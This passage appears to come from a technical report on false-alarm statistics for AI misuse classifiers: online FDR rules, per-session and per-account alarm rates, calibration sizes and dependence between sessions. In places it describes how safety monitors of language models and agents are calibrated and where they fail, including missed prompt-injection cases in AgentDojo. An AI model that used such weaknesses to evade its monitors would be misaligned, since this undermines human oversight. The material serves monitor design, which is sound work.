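This test provides little evidence about misuse, because 4.16% of time points in the server data are anomalous, a base rate more than 4,000 times that of the worked deployment. The p-values were also crude. Each came from a bell curve fitted to recent measurements, and when a server had several measurements at once, the test used the smallest p-value, which is too low on ordinary data. This may explain some of the missed targets. Rebjock and colleagues note that public datasets contain unrealistically many anomalies,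 and that a floor is of little use on such data.

Their most relevant result for a company choosing a method is in an appendix, where they used simulated data to plot precision against the share of anomalies caught, for each rule and for fixed thresholds. The rules with a floor had about the same curve as the fixed thresholds. The older rules did worse than both over at least part of the range.

So the budget did not make the detector any better at separating anomalies from ordinary points. Rebjock and colleagues argue that its advantage is letting users choose a precision target beforehand without labeled data, which a fixed threshold doesn't allow. This is a fair point when anomalies are common enough for the decaying-memory FDR to track precision. In their simulations, it no longer tracks precision when anomalies are very rare, so a user who asked for 90% precision would not get it.

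A more recent comparison seems to favour the budget, but its fixed threshold was loose. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (Shiraishi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule with a floor to e-values from simulated sensors, with anomalies 5% of the time. The rule kept the decaying-memory FDR below 0.1, while a fixed threshold detected more anomalies but exceeded that limit. The paper set the fixed threshold to 0.1, the same number as the FDR target, and did not test a stricter one, which would have raised fewer false alarms.

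### Newer remedies

*e-GAI* adds decaying memory to its e-value rules to remedy alpha-death, and its guarantee holds under weaker assumptions about dependence than that of LORD++. But its budget can only shrink. Each test permanently uses up an amount equal to its threshold divided by one plus the weighted number of recent alarms, and these amounts can never total more than α. If the weighted number never went above 400, which is about a day's alarms at the balance point, the thresholds over the life of the service could add up to only about 40, an amount the worked deployment would use in a day.

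These rules also work best when the user knows how long the stream will be. In a simulation with 500 tests, 40% of which had something to find, the basic e-value version of LORD detected 70% of the real findings when its first test used 1/500 of the budget. When the first test used 1/√500 of the budget (about 4.5%), it detected only 22%, and its last alarm came at test 275 on average.

Hao and colleagues instead add a small random amount to the threshold of an existing rule. At interaction t, the amount is equally likely to be anything from zero to κ × α/√t, where the user chooses the constant κ. The extra alarms add nothing to the alarm budget, so they can't set off a chain of further false alarms. With κ = 1 and a target α of 0.1, the worked deployment would have up to about 1,000 extra false alarms on the first day and 19,000 over the first year, with the rate falling to about 26 a day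 by the end of that year.

That is a tolerable number, and after a year without an alarm the added threshold would still average about 2.6 in 10 million, far above what LORD++ would have left. The FDR returns to its target in the long run if the service keeps finding misuse at a steady rate. But in a quiet period, every extra alarm is false. Hao and colleagues show that the larger the quiet period's share of the whole stream, the worse a missed case has to be, relative to a false alarm, to justify the extra alarms.

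*Structure-adaptive sequential testing*, which Gang, Sun and Wang published in 2023, adjusts the threshold to local patterns in the stream. *Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026) names it as a remedy for both alpha-death and piggybacking. The method could help with misuse that comes in bursts. Lu and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only in the long run and only if the statistical model is right, which is hard to check with so few confirmed cases to fit it to.

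The feedback rule that Lu and colleagues developed uses reviewers' findings, but it restores little budget when misuse is rare. When a reviewer confirms misuse, the rule restores the budget spent on that one test. At the balance point, refunds for all 1,000 daily cases would total about 0.0004, while the service spends 40 a day. The rule also doesn't take back the budget that a false alarm earned, even after a reviewer identifies the mistake.

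Lu and colleagues also use the same feedback in a way that looks more promising for a misuse team. If a company has several candidate scores, their method averages the recent p-values each score gave to confirmed cases and uses the averages to choose which score to rely on next. A better score catches more misuse at the same threshold, which helps far more than the refund does in the worked deployment.

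## Counting alarms per interaction, session or account

The false-positive rates in the previous sections mostly count interactions. But a false alarm can make someone lose a whole conversation, a half-finished agent task or an account, each of which contains many interactions. A rate such as 0.05% is therefore unclear unless the report states whether it is per interaction, session or account.

Suppose that 10 million accounts share the worked deployment's traffic equally, so that each has one session of 10 interactions a day. If false alarms are independent, the same classifier at the same threshold has all of these rates:

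| Unit | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| One benign interaction | 0.05% |
| One benign session of 10 interactions | 0.5% |
| One innocent account over a year | 84% |
| The whole deployment over a day | about 100% |

A company could truthfully advertise the 0.05% while about five in six of its innocent users ran into a false alarm every year.

Precision also depends on the unit. If the 1,000 daily cases of misuse come from 100 accounts that send 10 each, the classifier flags all 100 accounts, along with about 50,000 innocent ones. The share of alarms that are correct is then 1.8% when counted by interaction but 0.2% when counted by account.

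### From one interaction to a session

Let p be the false-positive rate per interaction and n the number of interactions in a benign session. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits that hold however the alarms depend on each other:

p ≤ chance of at least one false alarm in the session ≤ n × p

Suppose each interaction has a chance p of raising a false alarm, and a session has n interactions. The chance that the session has at least one false alarm is as low as p if false alarms always come together, so that a session has either n of them or none. It is as high as n × p if no session has more than one. (If n × p is more than one, the upper limit is one.) If the interactions are independent, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula from the second section.

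If false alarms are independent and the false-positive rate is 5%, a session with five chances of an alarm has a 22.6% probability of at least one false alarm. The probability is 40.1% with ten chances and 64.2% with twenty. Without independence, the probability for ten chances can range from 5%, if false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no session has more than one. Testing the classifier on more single interactions does not narrow that range, because the probability depends on how false alarms group into sessions. The worked deployment's 50,000 daily false alarms could fall on 5,000 sessions with ten each or on 50,000 sessions with one each.

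When n × p is small, assuming independence gives a probability very close to the upper limit. The gap is wider for an agent task with 1,000 model calls and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per call. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 39% under independence, but could be anywhere from 0.05% to 50% without that assumption. If an alarm stops the task, a rate that looks negligible for chat could make the service unusable for long agent runs.

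### Heavy users

If each benign interaction has a 0.05% chance of raising a false alarm, an account that sends 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day, has a 0.7% chance (0.9995^10,000) of having no false alarms that year. The chance of at least one is therefore 99.3%, and the expected number is five. For an account that sends 100 a year, the chance of at least one is 4.9%.

If an alarm only refuses one request, this difference is not obviously unfair, since both people lose one request in 2,000. It becomes unfair when the company counts alarms against the account. A rule to investigate any account with three alarms in a year would mostly detect heavy use, because it would catch 88% of innocent people who send 10,000 interactions and about 1 in 50,000 of those who send 100.

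Averages over accounts can hide how many false alarms the heaviest users get. If 1% of accounts send half the traffic, the share of accounts with at least one false alarm a year drops from 84% to about 61%, but each of the heaviest accounts has about 91 a year.

The company could instead give every account the same yearly risk of a false alarm, say 5%. The account with 10,000 interactions would then need a false-positive rate of about 0.0000051 per interaction. With the bell curves used earlier, the classifier would catch 56% of misuse on that account, compared with about 90% on the account with 100 interactions. An attacker could also send thousands of harmless requests to qualify for the more lenient threshold. For refusals, one threshold for everybody is probably better, and the adjustment for volume belongs in the rules for acting against accounts.

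### Calibrating on the highest score in each session

A company can limit false alarms per session without knowing how the alarms within a session depend on each other. It can collect benign sessions, note the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only the permitted share of those scores cross. A session raises an alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so this measures the per-session false-alarm rate directly.

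Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this approach. Their monitor scores an output as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a single fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they use n sequences known to be safe and pick the loosest value for which

(number of safe sequences that raise an alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 1,000 safe conversations and a target of 5%, at most 49 of the conversations may raise an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over the calibration samples the company might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that allows too many false alarms. A stricter version replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound, so that only a small, chosen fraction of samples can produce a threshold that exceeds the target.

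Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two monitors called e-valuators, which are based on e-values, the betting-style evidence described earlier. Each e-valuator uses a separate model for each step, trained to estimate whether the scores so far look more like a safe or an unsafe sequence. One e-valuator uses a theoretical threshold, and the other uses one calibrated on held-out data.

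The tests covered three kinds of output. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker Mistral model worked through mathematics problems step by step, and a sequence counted as "unsafe" if it ended in a wrong answer. The second used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to get harmful output from a model, and the classifier Llama Guard scored each conversation turn by turn. The third used FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, which a small model trained for the purpose scored token by token.

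The single threshold kept false alarms within its target in all of these tests. So did the e-value monitors, except that the one with the theoretical threshold exceeded its target on the Mistral solutions when that target was 5% or 10%. The e-value monitors caught more wrong answers in mathematics, and one of them caught more of the harmful conversations in the red-teaming data than any other monitor, but the single threshold had the best detection on FineHarm. The single threshold also raised its correct alarms earlier in every test, and in mathematics it did so about halfway through the solution. Part of that lead may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They averaged it only over the sequences each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

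For a misuse screen, the choice between these alarm rules seems to matter less than the quality of the score. Detection came close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model was trained for that exact task, but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations, where it was not. In another test, on mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the dedicated scoring model with the solver's confidence in its words. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%.

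Those targets are also very loose. Even 5% per session would mean 500,000 false alarms a day in the worked deployment.

A single threshold for all sessions brings back the problem of heavy use, because the limit on false alarms applies to the average across sessions. Suppose nine sessions in ten have 5 interactions and the tenth has 200. If false alarms are independent and the company calibrates to a 0.5% false-alarm rate per session overall, the rate is about 0.1% for short sessions and 4% for long ones. Calibrating separately by length would help, but a session's final length is unknown while it is still running. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work, which would not require knowing the final length.

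Researchers who monitor agents have started to count the same way. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that warns when an agent is about to fail its task, and defines the false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs with any alert. The researchers calibrated the threshold on successful runs with a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, and the monitor then caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. The Iris Cyber Probe, covered in a later section, also has a per-session calibration.

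### Good scores and poor alarms

Gao's study shows that a good score can still fail to produce a usable alarm. Gao examined monitors in four settings and set thresholds using only benign calibration data, but had already seen earlier benchmark results for two of the settings, Models Under Pressure and LASR. The usual measure of a score's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for guessing. The table shows results for the monitor that combined the model's activations with the visible text.

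| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at a 5% limit | Caught at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

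AgentDojo is the closest of the four to misuse. An agent reads a tool result in which someone has hidden an instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow it. Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit, as if a system were retrying the task. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts crossed the threshold.

One secondary monitor in this setting, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold set for a 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Some of the gap is probably because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold is set on whole cases and has to stay above the highest of up to ten safe scores in nearly every benign case. The AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that would raise far too many alarms to be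 usable.

Gao later regrouped the same scores into smaller units and recalibrated each time. At the 5% limit, the monitor that read only visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case, 6 of 31 with three, 3 of 33 with five and 2 of 38 with ten. The counts are small, and changing the number of attempts also changes which cases contain an unsafe attempt. Still, anyone who relied on the one-attempt result would have badly overestimated how many unsafe cases the monitor catches in a system that retries.

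By contrast, with the AgentDojo thresholds set for a 10% limit, the three main monitors raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 benign test cases (18.7% or 20.0%). Gao calculated that 14 or more would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test tasks apparently differed from the calibration tasks in a way that raised benign scores, even though both came from the same benchmark, and live traffic changes more than tasks within one benchmark do.

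False alarms were also spread unevenly across tasks. At the 5% limit, both false alarms from the text-only monitor came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where its false alarm rate was 14%, compared with under 3% overall. A company that reports one rate for all its customers could likewise be wrongly flagging one group much more often than the others.

A better AUROC does not even guarantee better alarms. In the LASR setting, Gao trained a score specifically for the range of low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. (A similar attempt for the 5% limit backfired, and detection dropped from 72% to 57%.)

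This is evidence that such failures happen, but it gives little indication of how often. AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench each involved one 7-billion-parameter model, and the 38 unsafe AgentDojo cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. But a misuse team could repeat the exercise on its own data fairly easily, and a vendor's advertised AUROC is no substitute for doing so.

### How many benign sessions are enough

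ST-WebAgentBench has no threshold in the table because there were only 23 benign units to calibrate on. To see why that is too few, suppose a company puts its threshold at the highest score among m benign sessions. The threshold is too loose if more than a share α of all benign sessions would cross it. That can happen only if none of the m sessions in the sample came from the top-scoring share α, and the chance of that is (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance at or below δ, the company needs

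m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

A 5% limit with 95% confidence (α = δ = 0.05) requires 59 sessions, since with 58 the chance of a bad threshold is still 5.1%. At the same confidence, a 10% limit requires 29 sessions, which is also more than 23, and a limit of 0.05%, the rate in the worked deployment, requires about 5,990.

Earlier, the same calculation gave the deployment in the worked example a 95% chance of a false alarm within 5,990 benign interactions. A company can be confident that a rate is below 0.05% only after monitoring long enough that a higher rate would almost certainly have been detected.

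The looser guarantee, which holds only on average, needs far less data. If a sample of n sessions contains no alarms, the formula from Schirmer and colleagues is met when 1/(n + 1) is at or below the target, so 19 sessions are enough for a 5% target and 1,999 for 0.05%.

A threshold set from the minimum sample size is valid but stricter than necessary, so it misses misuse that a lower threshold could catch. On average, a new benign session scores above the highest of 5,990 earlier ones only 0.017% of the time, about a third of the permitted rate. With about 31,400 sessions, the company could use the tenth-highest score as the threshold, which would raise the average rate to 0.032%, and with about 234,000 it could use the hundredth-highest and reach 0.043%.

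These have to be independent sessions. Six thousand interactions from sixty people don't qualify, and neither do ten retries of the same task. The sessions also have to be benign, which is hard to ensure. If each of the worked deployment's 1,000 daily cases of misuse is in a separate session, a random sample of 5,990 sessions has a 45% chance of containing at least one. That session would probably have the highest score in the sample, and the company would then set its threshold at the score of a real attack. Someone should therefore read the top-scoring sessions before the company uses the sample to set a threshold.

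Checking a yearly limit of 1% per account takes only 299 innocent accounts, but the company has to observe each of them for a year, and by then it will probably have replaced the classifier. It can't check very small limits this way, since a limit of one in a trillion would take about three trillion accounts. A company that wants to promise such a rate has to calculate it from a larger one, using assumptions it can't fully test.

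### Waiting for several alarms

The calculation usually assumes that the company waits for several alarms before acting on an account. The next table uses the earlier example of 10 million accounts with 10 interactions a day and counts alarms over a single day. It assumes that false alarms are independent and compares two ways in which the same 1,000 harmful requests might arrive.

| Alarms required | Innocent accounts flagged per day | Misusers flagged, if 100 accounts send 10 harmful requests each | Misusers flagged, if 1,000 accounts send one each |
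|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,900 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 112 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 100 | 0.01 |

When misuse is persistent, requiring three alarms with the same classifier reduces the number of innocent accounts flagged from 49,900 a day to about one a week, without missing any of the 100 misusers. The rule is useless against one-off misuse, so the company could keep refusing requests on single alarms and use the count only for closing accounts.

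Retries quickly weaken this result. If one in ten people who are mistakenly refused rephrases the question and raises a second alarm, the number of innocent accounts with two alarms rises from 112 to around 5,000 a day. Counting at most one alarm per session would prevent this, but evidence would take longer to accumulate. It would not help where false alarms recur in separate sessions, which the next section covers.

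In August 2021, Apple announced a rule of this kind as part of a plan to detect known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in photos uploaded to iCloud. Software on the phone would reduce each photo to a short fingerprint, designed to still match after resizing or cropping, and compare it with fingerprints of known illegal images. Encryption would prevent Apple's servers from reading or counting the matches until the account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set initially at 30. A second, independent fingerprint check and a human reviewer would then have to confirm the matches before Apple disabled the account and reported it.

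Apple (2021) explained the choice of 30 matches in a review of the plan's security. In a test on 100 million photos that were not CSAM, the system made three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse false-match rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any actual one, then set the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. Educated Guesswork's blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that these figures imply a size for that library, which is roughly six million photos if false matches are independent.

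For an ordinary library of 10,000 photos, Apple's assumed rate gives a 1% chance of at least one false match. The chance of at least two is about 1 in 20,000, and of at least three about 1 in 6 million. Across a billion such accounts, a rule that acted on a single match would flag 10 million innocent people. If the chance of a wrongful flag were one in a trillion per account, there would be a one in a thousand chance of even one wrongful flag across the billion accounts.

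Apple stated its false-alarm rate per account in two ways. Its security review gives the rate for "any given account" without specifying a period, while Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) puts it at less than one in a trillion per year. Whether the rate is annual hardly matters at odds this low, but it would matter for a misuse screen with a 1% limit, because 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over ten years.

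In *Apple's CSAM detection technology* (2021), an assessment written for Apple, the computer scientist David Forsyth wrote that the system misses individual illegal photos at a "moderate" rate but is nearly certain to notice an attempt to store many of them. If it missed half, for example, it would still almost always find 30 matches in a collection of 100. It could never flag a collection of 20, which is too small to contain 30 matches.

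Critics questioned the assumptions behind the one-in-a-trillion figure. Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew nothing about the test photos beyond the 500,000 that were pornographic, and that the false-match rate might not be the same for every kind of image. Educated Guesswork considered the procedure reasonable for chance errors but worthless against an attacker, who could craft innocent-looking pictures that match known fingerprints. Apple intended its second fingerprint check and human reviewers to catch such pictures.

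The plan was never tested in practice. Apple postponed it after heavy criticism and dropped it in December 2022, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). The reasons Apple later gave, as reported in IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), were that scanning could create new openings for data thieves and lead to bulk surveillance, and did not include the false-alarm calculation.

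An AI company would start from a much weaker position than Apple, because the false-positive rate in the worked deployment is 500 times Apple's pessimistic assumption and misuse classifiers have to classify by meaning instead of matching copies of known images. If the company wants no more than a one in a million chance per year of wrongly acting against an account, it must wait for 4 alarms before acting against someone who sends 100 interactions a year, and 20 for someone who sends 10,000. A thief who took over the busier account could send around 17 harmful requests before the account reached 20 alarms, even though the owner's false alarms also count toward the total.

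An account can also cover many people. A business may serve thousands of customers through a single account with an AI provider, and one malicious customer could send enough harmful requests to get the whole business cut off. This is similar to planting pictures in someone else's library, and raising the number of alarms required would only make the attack take longer. Reviewers would need to see which of the business's customers had sent the requests.

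Traffic also never stops, unlike a photo library, so alarms need to be counted within a time window. If alarms never expire, an innocent person who sends 10,000 interactions a year will reach 20 alarms after about four years. A shorter window lets the company act on fewer alarms. If the count resets every calendar month instead of every year, eight alarms are enough to meet the same yearly limit for that account. The company can then act sooner against a burst of misuse, but a patient attacker can make several harmful requests every month without reaching eight alarms.

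## Dependence between sessions

Most of the calculations so far assume that the result for one benign session does not help predict the next. Real traffic often violates this assumption. A crime novelist may ask about poisons every week, and the classifier may make the same mistake each time. A business's software may send one template thousands of times a day, changing only a name or a date. A prompt can spread on social media until thousands of unrelated users have pasted it into the service. Screening also changes behavior, since some people try again after a mistaken refusal and others drop the subject.

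The screening system also creates dependence, because a company usually computes all its p-values from one sample of benign traffic. If that sample happens to contain too few high scores, later p-values are too small for as long as the company uses it. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, list such data reuse among the common causes of dependence, along with holidays and weekends, which can affect many results at once.

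### 100,000 copies of one template

Suppose a business sends 100,000 copies of one harmless template. Every copy gets the same score, so either all of them raise an alarm or none does, and the chance that all of them do is the usual 0.05%. The table compares these copies with 100,000 unrelated harmless requests at the same false-positive rate. The last two rows assume the service also raises 50 correct alarms in the same period.

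| | 100,000 independent requests | 100,000 copies of one template |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 7 | 2,235 |
| Chance of no false alarm | 2 in 10 billion trillion | 99.95% |
| Average wait for the first false alarm, if all traffic were like this | 2,000 interactions | About 200 million interactions |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | About 50% | 0.05% |
| Marginal FDR | 50% | 50% |

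Dependence between sessions does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it can greatly lengthen the average wait for the first one. A company whose traffic consisted of such templates could report an average run length of two days instead of 1.7 seconds and still raise just as many false alarms over the years.

The FDR drops to 0.05% because the template nearly always passes. When it doesn't, 100,000 of the 100,050 alarms are false. The marginal FDR depends only on the expected numbers of false and total alarms, so clustering doesn't affect it here.

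If all of the worked deployment's daily traffic came from 1,000 such templates, it would still average about 50,000 false alarms a day. But 61% of days would have none, 30% would have 100,000, and 9% would have at least 200,000. A manager who saw a quiet week would learn very little about the next one.

The copies don't have to behave identically for this to matter. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' alarms, then for n copies with false-positive rate a,

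variance of the number of false alarms = n × a × (1 − a) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 100,000 copies and a correlation of only 1%, the standard deviation is about 224, compared with 7 for independent requests.

### What can replace independence

Sequential methods can often rely on a weaker condition than independence. The next benign interaction must have a probability of at most a of raising an alarm, whatever has happened so far. Each benign interaction then passes with probability at least 1 − a given that the earlier ones did, so the chance of getting through n of them without a false alarm is at least (1 − a)^n. Summing over n gives an average run length of at least 1/a, the same bound as under independence. The condition also makes large clusters of false alarms unlikely. With a = 0.05%, the number of false alarms among 100,000 benign interactions will rarely exceed 50 by more than about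 20.

The template violates this condition because once the first copy has raised an alarm, the second is certain to raise one too. If the first copy passes, the second is certain to pass at the same threshold. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2018), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, show that a rule may even retest the same p-value later at a looser threshold. If a benign p-value was above the old threshold α, its chance of being at or below a new threshold u is (u − α)/(1 − α), which is less than u. Repetition therefore breaks the bound only when it follows an alarm.

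Dependence between sessions can cause many false alarms under LORD++, the budget rule that loosens its threshold after each alarm. With a target of 10% and the settings used earlier, its first threshold is 0.0025. Suppose a new service's first 100,000 interactions are copies of one benign template. The first copy has a 0.25% chance of raising an alarm. If it does, the threshold loosens and all the other copies raise alarms too. The expected number of false alarms is 250 and the marginal FDR is 99.6%, almost ten times the target. The FDR is only 0.25%, because there is usually no alarm.

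Users who react to refusals can break the bound in the same way. Suppose that one in ten people who get a mistaken refusal rephrases the request within a minute and triggers a second alarm. About 69,000 interactions arrive in that minute, so the retry adds roughly 1.4 in a million to the average chance that each one raises a false alarm. This increase is negligible at a threshold of 0.0005, but at 0.0000004, the level the budget reached in the earlier example, it makes the chance more than four times the assumed value.

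One false alarm can also lead to thousands more if a screenshot of an absurd refusal spreads and people paste in the same harmless question to see for themselves. People who give up after a refusal don't invalidate the bound, because they only make another false alarm less likely.

*SCORE* (2026) tested 12 online rules on simulated streams in which each result depended partly on the one before. All 12 kept the FDR below their 5% target throughout when the p-values or e-values were valid given the past, but FDR control failed badly when the p-values were valid only on average over all possible histories.

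*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that e-detectors, the running measures of evidence from the section on run length, failed on real streams of forecasts, raising alarms in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested. Switching to a different detector did not help, because the input p-values did not meet the assumptions. The paper recommends that anyone who advertises a false-alarm guarantee also report how often the deployed system raises alarms on clean data, and check for dependence. A misuse team could do both with fairly little effort.

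The condition is also hard to meet by design. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* proves that if a continuous p-value is valid given the information used to set its threshold, then either it is independent of that information or some other valid p-value is never larger and sometimes smaller. In the second case, the company is giving up detections. The company could get closer to independence by comparing requests sent soon after a refusal only with benign requests sent soon after a refusal. Retries tend to score high as a group, so each would then need a higher score to raise an alarm.

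A company could also state how much dependence it expects. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), the user specifies, for every possible history, a range of distributions for the next observation. The monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit for any process within those ranges. Ranges wide enough to include retries would preserve the guarantee but would presumably make real misuse slower to detect.

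### Waiting before alarms count

Zrnic and colleagues adapt LORD++ to handle dependence that fades with time. They assume local dependence, meaning that each p-value may depend in any way on the previous L p-values but is independent of all earlier ones. Their version sets each threshold without using the last L results. An alarm still adds to the alarm budget, but only after a delay of L interactions.

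If a template runs for an hour, L is about 4.2 million interactions in the worked deployment. Once traffic is steady, such a delay has little effect, because alarms from an hour ago add to the budget for current tests. The delay matters more at launch, when no alarm adds to the budget for the first hour. By the end of that hour, the threshold is about 2.7 in 10 billion and the classifier catches about 5% of misuse in the bell-curve model. With a delay of a week, it would catch only about 1% of the first week's misuse.

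The novelist's questions may recur for years, though, and the method handles them poorly. Zrnic and colleagues require that once an alarm starts to count, it counts toward every later threshold. So a January alarm on the novelist's question can't count toward anyone's threshold until the novelist stops asking. As L grows, the rule turns into alpha-spending, in which alarms don't raise later thresholds.

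*Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* drops the requirement, but the threshold for the novelist's next request could then depend only on results from before the novelist's first request. The paper's limit on the FDR itself also assumes positive dependence, which roughly means that low p-values tend to occur together. In its simulations of 500 tests, grouped in blocks of up to 50 with correlations of up to 0.6, the FDR stayed within its target.

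The same delay handles tests that overlap in time. Zrnic and colleagues simulated a shortcut in which LORD set each threshold from the finished tests and ignored those still running. The shortcut exceeded its 5% target unless at least 40% of the tests had a real effect to detect, and misuse is far rarer than that. Robertson and colleagues describe a method that processes tests in batches and, under independence, controls the FDR within each batch as well as overall. It has to wait for the whole batch, so it can't be used to decide whether to refuse a request.

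Rebjock and colleagues add the same delay to their rule whose threshold has a floor above zero. With the delay, the guarantee covers only a marginal version of the decaying-memory FDR.

### LOND and its correction

Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, introduced a simpler budget rule called LOND (levels based on number of discoveries). Its threshold for interaction t is

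α_t = α × γ_t × (number of alarms so far + 1)

where α is the target and the shares γ_1, γ_2 and so on add up to at most one. Each alarm raises all later thresholds, and it doesn't matter when the alarm occurred.

The original theorem on LOND's control of the false discovery rate (FDR) requires that, given the number of alarms so far, a benign interaction's chance of raising an alarm is no greater than its expected threshold. This condition doesn't require independence. Zrnic and colleagues later proved that LOND also controls the FDR under positive dependence. Identical templates and retries seem to create positive dependence. Account suspensions may not, because an alarm that suspends a user also removes that user's later high scores.

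To allow for any dependence at all, LOND needs a correction, which is to divide each threshold by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t

A simplified version of the proof shows where this sum comes from. A benign interaction raises an alarm when its p-value is at most c × R, where c is α × γ_t and R is the total number of alarms. That alarm is then 1/R of the total. In the worst case, R is always just large enough for the alarm to be raised, so it is 1 when the p-value is below c, 2 when it is between c and 2c, and so on. Each of these ranges has probability c, so the expected share is c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) instead of c.

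This worst case can occur for the Benjamini–Hochberg method, on which LOND is modelled. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2026), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, cite a result by Guo and Rao that, for some patterns of dependence, the method's FDR equals its target multiplied by this sum, up to 100%. With a target of 10%, the FDR could reach 100% after 12,367 tests.

The sum is about 19 after the worked deployment's first 100 million interactions. If the company plans for one day only and gives every interaction an equal share, uncorrected LOND has a threshold of about 2 in 10 million after 200 alarms and catches 31% of misuse in the bell-curve model. With the same number of alarms at the end of the day, corrected LOND has a threshold of about 1.1 in 100 million and catches 15%. Corrected LOND would do worse than this in practice because it would take longer to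 reach 200 alarms.

Most of the loss from the correction comes on the first day, because the sum grows slowly, reaching only about 25 after a year. This weakens Rebjock and colleagues' objection that the correction makes thresholds "essentially null in the long term".

### Rules that use e-values

Xu and Ramdas avoid the correction by replacing p-values with e-values, which average at most one when an interaction is benign. Their e-LOND rule calculates α_t in the same way as LOND and raises an alarm when the e-value is at least 1/α_t. In the simplified notation, a benign interaction with e-value E raises an alarm when c × R × E is at least one, so its share of the alarms satisfies

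1/R ≤ c × E

The expected value of the right-hand side is at most c, no matter how R and E depend on each other. Summing over all benign interactions gives an FDR of at most α.

In Xu and Ramdas's simulation of 1,000 tests, e-LOND always detected more than corrected LOND. It also beat the delayed version of LORD once dependence extended over 150 to 250 tests, depending on signal strength. That suggests waiting is better when dependence is short relative to the stream. The comparison probably favours e-LOND, though, because Xu and Ramdas derived the p-values for the other rules from e-values.

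Fischer and colleagues proved that the guarantees of e-LOND and corrected LOND also hold at data-dependent stopping times, such as an unscheduled review. Their own rule, online e-BH, never withdraws an alarm but can flag an earlier interaction once enough later ones look suspicious, so it makes at least as many detections as e-LOND.

The difference can be large. Suppose the company again plans for one day with equal shares and a target of 10%. It gives an interaction an e-value of 5 million if the p-value is at most 2 in 10 million, and zero otherwise, so that the average on benign traffic is one. e-LOND needs an e-value of a billion for its first alarm, so it never raises an alarm. Online e-BH flags r interactions as soon as r of them have e-values of at least a billion divided by r. With e-values of 5 million, that takes 200 interactions. In the bell-curve model, about 310 cases of misuse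 and 20 benign interactions get this e-value each day. Online e-BH would flag nothing for about 14.5 hours, then flag 200 interactions at once, and after that immediately flag each new interaction with an e-value of 5 million.

This is far too late to refuse a request but could be useful for reviewing accounts. *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (Fisher, 2021) describes a compromise that uses p-values. Each decision has its own deadline, and the rule can add an alarm until then. A company could allow no time for refusals and thirty days for account reviews. To control the false discovery rate under any form of dependence, the rule needs the same kind of correction as LOND.

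The main difficulty with e-values is getting ones large enough to be useful. If the company in the example had set its cutoff at 0.0005, each qualifying interaction would get an e-value of only 2,000. Online e-BH would need 500,000 such interactions before it flagged anything, and only about 50,900 a day would qualify. A general-purpose conversion that needs no cutoff, one divided by twice the square root of the p-value, turns a p-value of 2 in 10 million into an e-value of only about 1,100.

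The e-values also have to be valid, and a calibration error loosens the FDR limit just as it does with p-values. But they only have to average at most one over all possible histories, including random draws of the calibration sample, so they suit the shared-sample problem, which waiting does not solve. By contrast, *e-GAI* requires its versions of LORD and SAFFRON to use e-values that are valid given the past.

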